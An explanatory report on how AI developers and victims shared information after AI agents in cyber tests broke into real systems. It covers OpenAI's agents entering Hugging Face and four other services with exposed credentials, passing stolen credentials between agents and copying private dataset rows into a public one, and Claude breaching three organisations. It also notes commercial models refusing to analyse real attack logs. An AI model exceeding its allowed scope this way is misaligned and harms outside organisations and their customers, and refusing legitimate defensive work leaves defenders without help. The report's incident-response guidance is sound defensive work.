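The companies needed very little evidence to make the connection, and neither had to hand over customer data or a full set of logs. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

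If Hugging Face already had the server's name on 17 July and had mentioned it when OpenAI called, OpenAI could have started checking its agents two days before the alert. A victim that finds a supplier's name in an attacker's traffic should therefore tell that supplier's security team, even if the supplier looks like another victim.

In the meantime, Hugging Face had to treat the intrusion as a possible crime and reported it to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, although its chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

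OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning its research network, and the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI shut down an internal software service after finding that someone had taken control of it, but it resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Neither event showed that Hugging Face was in danger. On 10 July, however, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and passed them to other agents. If OpenAI had noticed this and warned Hugging Face that day, Hugging Face could have cancelled the credentials before the break-in began. The agents might have found other credentials, but Hugging Face would at least have known what to watch for. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

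Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. Other affected parties got less information. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. It promised to keep notifying the services' owners directly, so the account holders depend on the services to tell them.

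One of the other companies was Modal, which runs software for its customers. The agents broke into one customer's application, but Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. OpenAI identified another affected company only as "Organization 1" in its technical report. Withholding the name was reasonable if OpenAI had told the company privately, since OpenAI found no damage there beyond the use of one account. But on 29 July, Fortune (2026) wrote that details were still "coming in piecemeal", so companies that used several of these services had to follow a series of updates to learn whether the incident might concern them.

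Hugging Face's customers needed information from both Hugging Face and OpenAI. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets. OpenAI found that one agent had copied a small number of rows from a private dataset into a public one. The private dataset's owner would want to know which rows the agent copied, how long they were public and who downloaded them. OpenAI's records of the agent's actions could help answer the first question, and Hugging Face's logs could help with the other two.

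A developer that has caused harm has reason to be careful about what it shares. OpenAI's outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, worked for its lawyers, which can keep some of their findings out of court. OpenAI still contributed to Hugging Face's investigation and let the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research study the agents' behaviour. Victims can make such cooperation easier by asking for facts, such as times and stolen credentials, separately from opinions about who was at fault.

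Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the commercial models it tried first refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished the work in hours rather than the usual days. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. A company would do better to apply for such access, or test an open model, before it is attacked.

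OpenAI's disclosure also led to warnings for other victims. According to Sophos, a security vendor, Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April, and contacted the victims. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed. Without Anthropic's review, they might never have found out. An organisation that deleted its logs after 90 days might also have had no April logs to check Anthropic's account against.

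### How Anthropic's customers learned of the October intrusion

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up, used AI agents to get into some of the software Anthropic uses for sales, personnel and IT. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that Cathedral was taking part in a programme that lets outside researchers test Anthropic's systems. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of failing to disclose all of its testing and of exaggerating what the findings meant for national security. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible.

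Anthropic stopped the intrusion much faster than it told its customers about it. 서 and 최 (2026), in *앤트로픽서 국내 기업 계정 100여 건 유출*, an article from the Korean news site iNews24, give these dates for the case, except for the public disclosure, which Chowdhary dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since Anthropic noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Cathedral got into Anthropic's systems | – |
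| 10 October | Anthropic noticed and cut off the access | 0 |
| 26 October | Cathedral made the intrusion public | 16 |
| 31 October | Anthropic reported the leak to South Korea's privacy regulator | 21 |
| 7 November | Anthropic notified business customers in South Korea and elsewhere | 28 |

The leak included information on about 100 South Korean business accounts, such as names, email addresses, account numbers, subscription levels, and usage and spending figures. Anthropic said the intruders had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, but a criminal could still use the leaked details to write a convincing email about an unpaid Anthropic bill.

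The delay was less harmful than it might have been because Cathedral was a known company and confirmed in writing that it had deleted the data and would not use it. As far as the published list shows, customers also had no stolen passwords to replace. Anthropic may have needed time to work out whose details were in the affected systems.

Even so, four weeks is a long time. By mid-October, Anthropic could probably have sent customers a short notice saying that someone had entered its sales systems, that it was still checking whose details they contained, and that staff should be suspicious of emails about their accounts. Instead, the intrusion was in the news 12 days before Anthropic notified customers. An early notice would have worried some companies whose data was safe, but that seems minor compared with letting the others warn their finance departments.

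Hugging Face got a faster warning than Anthropic's customers did, and it needed one more urgently because the agents had taken working credentials. But the difference also reflects the fact that Hugging Face's security staff were already in contact with OpenAI's, while most of Anthropic's customers could only wait for a message.

### What to agree before an incident

A company and its AI developer can settle five things in advance:

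| Subject | A reasonable agreement | Problem it would reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Two named people on each side whom the other can reach at any hour | Attackers gained control of a cloud account in about three hours |
| Notice deadlines | A first warning within 24 hours of a well-founded suspicion, then regular updates | Anthropic's customers waited 28 days |
| Log retention | A year of sign-ins, key use and outgoing connections, which either side can ask the other to preserve | Victims learned in July of intrusions that began in April |
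| Identity checks | The recipient calls back on a number in the contract, and neither side asks for a password | Criminals pose as trusted companies |
| Joint exercises | One practice a year with a realistic alert, outside office hours | Staff do not know who can cancel a key |

The time limit for warning customers should start when the developer has good reason to suspect harm, not when it finishes investigating. The first warning can be brief if it separates what the developer knows from what it only suspects. It should also state whether the customer may share it with its security vendor.

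Keeping a year of logs is reasonable because Anthropic's September report covered some activity that Anthropic had stopped nine months earlier. Storing every network record for that long can be expensive, so a company with a small budget could keep only records of sign-ins, new credentials and large outgoing transfers, the ones it would most need to check a late warning. Any company should also check which records its contract lets the developer keep.

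Identity checks matter because a real alert can look like a scam. The GTG-50014 attackers used fraudulent phone calls and imitation websites to trick employees into giving them access. An employee who gets a call about a stolen AI key should hang up and dial the agreed number. The developer should do the same if someone claiming to represent a victim asks what it knows, because the caller may be the attacker trying to find out whether anyone has noticed the attack.

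Developers' published terms cover these subjects unevenly, and some place more duties on the customer than on the developer. For example, OpenAI's Trusted Access addendum requires customers to report misused credentials immediately but does not guarantee them notice before OpenAI suspends access. When OpenAI mentioned escalation paths for enterprise customers in December 2025, it gave no contact, deadline or opening hours.

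European law fills part of the gap. Under the GDPR, a developer that handles personal data on a company's behalf must tell the company about a breach of that data "without undue delay". This would cover a theft of employees' prompts from the developer's servers. Neither the GDPR nor NIS2 would normally cover a criminal's use of the model against the company's network, so a company that wants a warning about that has to ask for it in the contract.

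A company can test whether these procedures work by running an exercise. The developer, or a security vendor playing its part, could call on a Friday evening to report that someone abroad is using one of the company's AI keys. Staff would then have to verify the call, find the program that uses the key, save the logs, cancel the key and get the program running again with a new one. They should time each step. If cancelling the key takes five hours because the only engineer with permission is away, a faster alert would not fix that delay.

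Most small companies can't negotiate special terms with OpenAI or Anthropic, or expect either to join an incident response exercise. They can list their API keys and the people responsible for each, set spending limits, and make sure the contact address on their account with each developer belongs to a team that reads it. They can also ask their security vendor to take urgent calls at night. If a developer finds that an attacker has one of their keys, its warning will then reach someone who can cancel the key.
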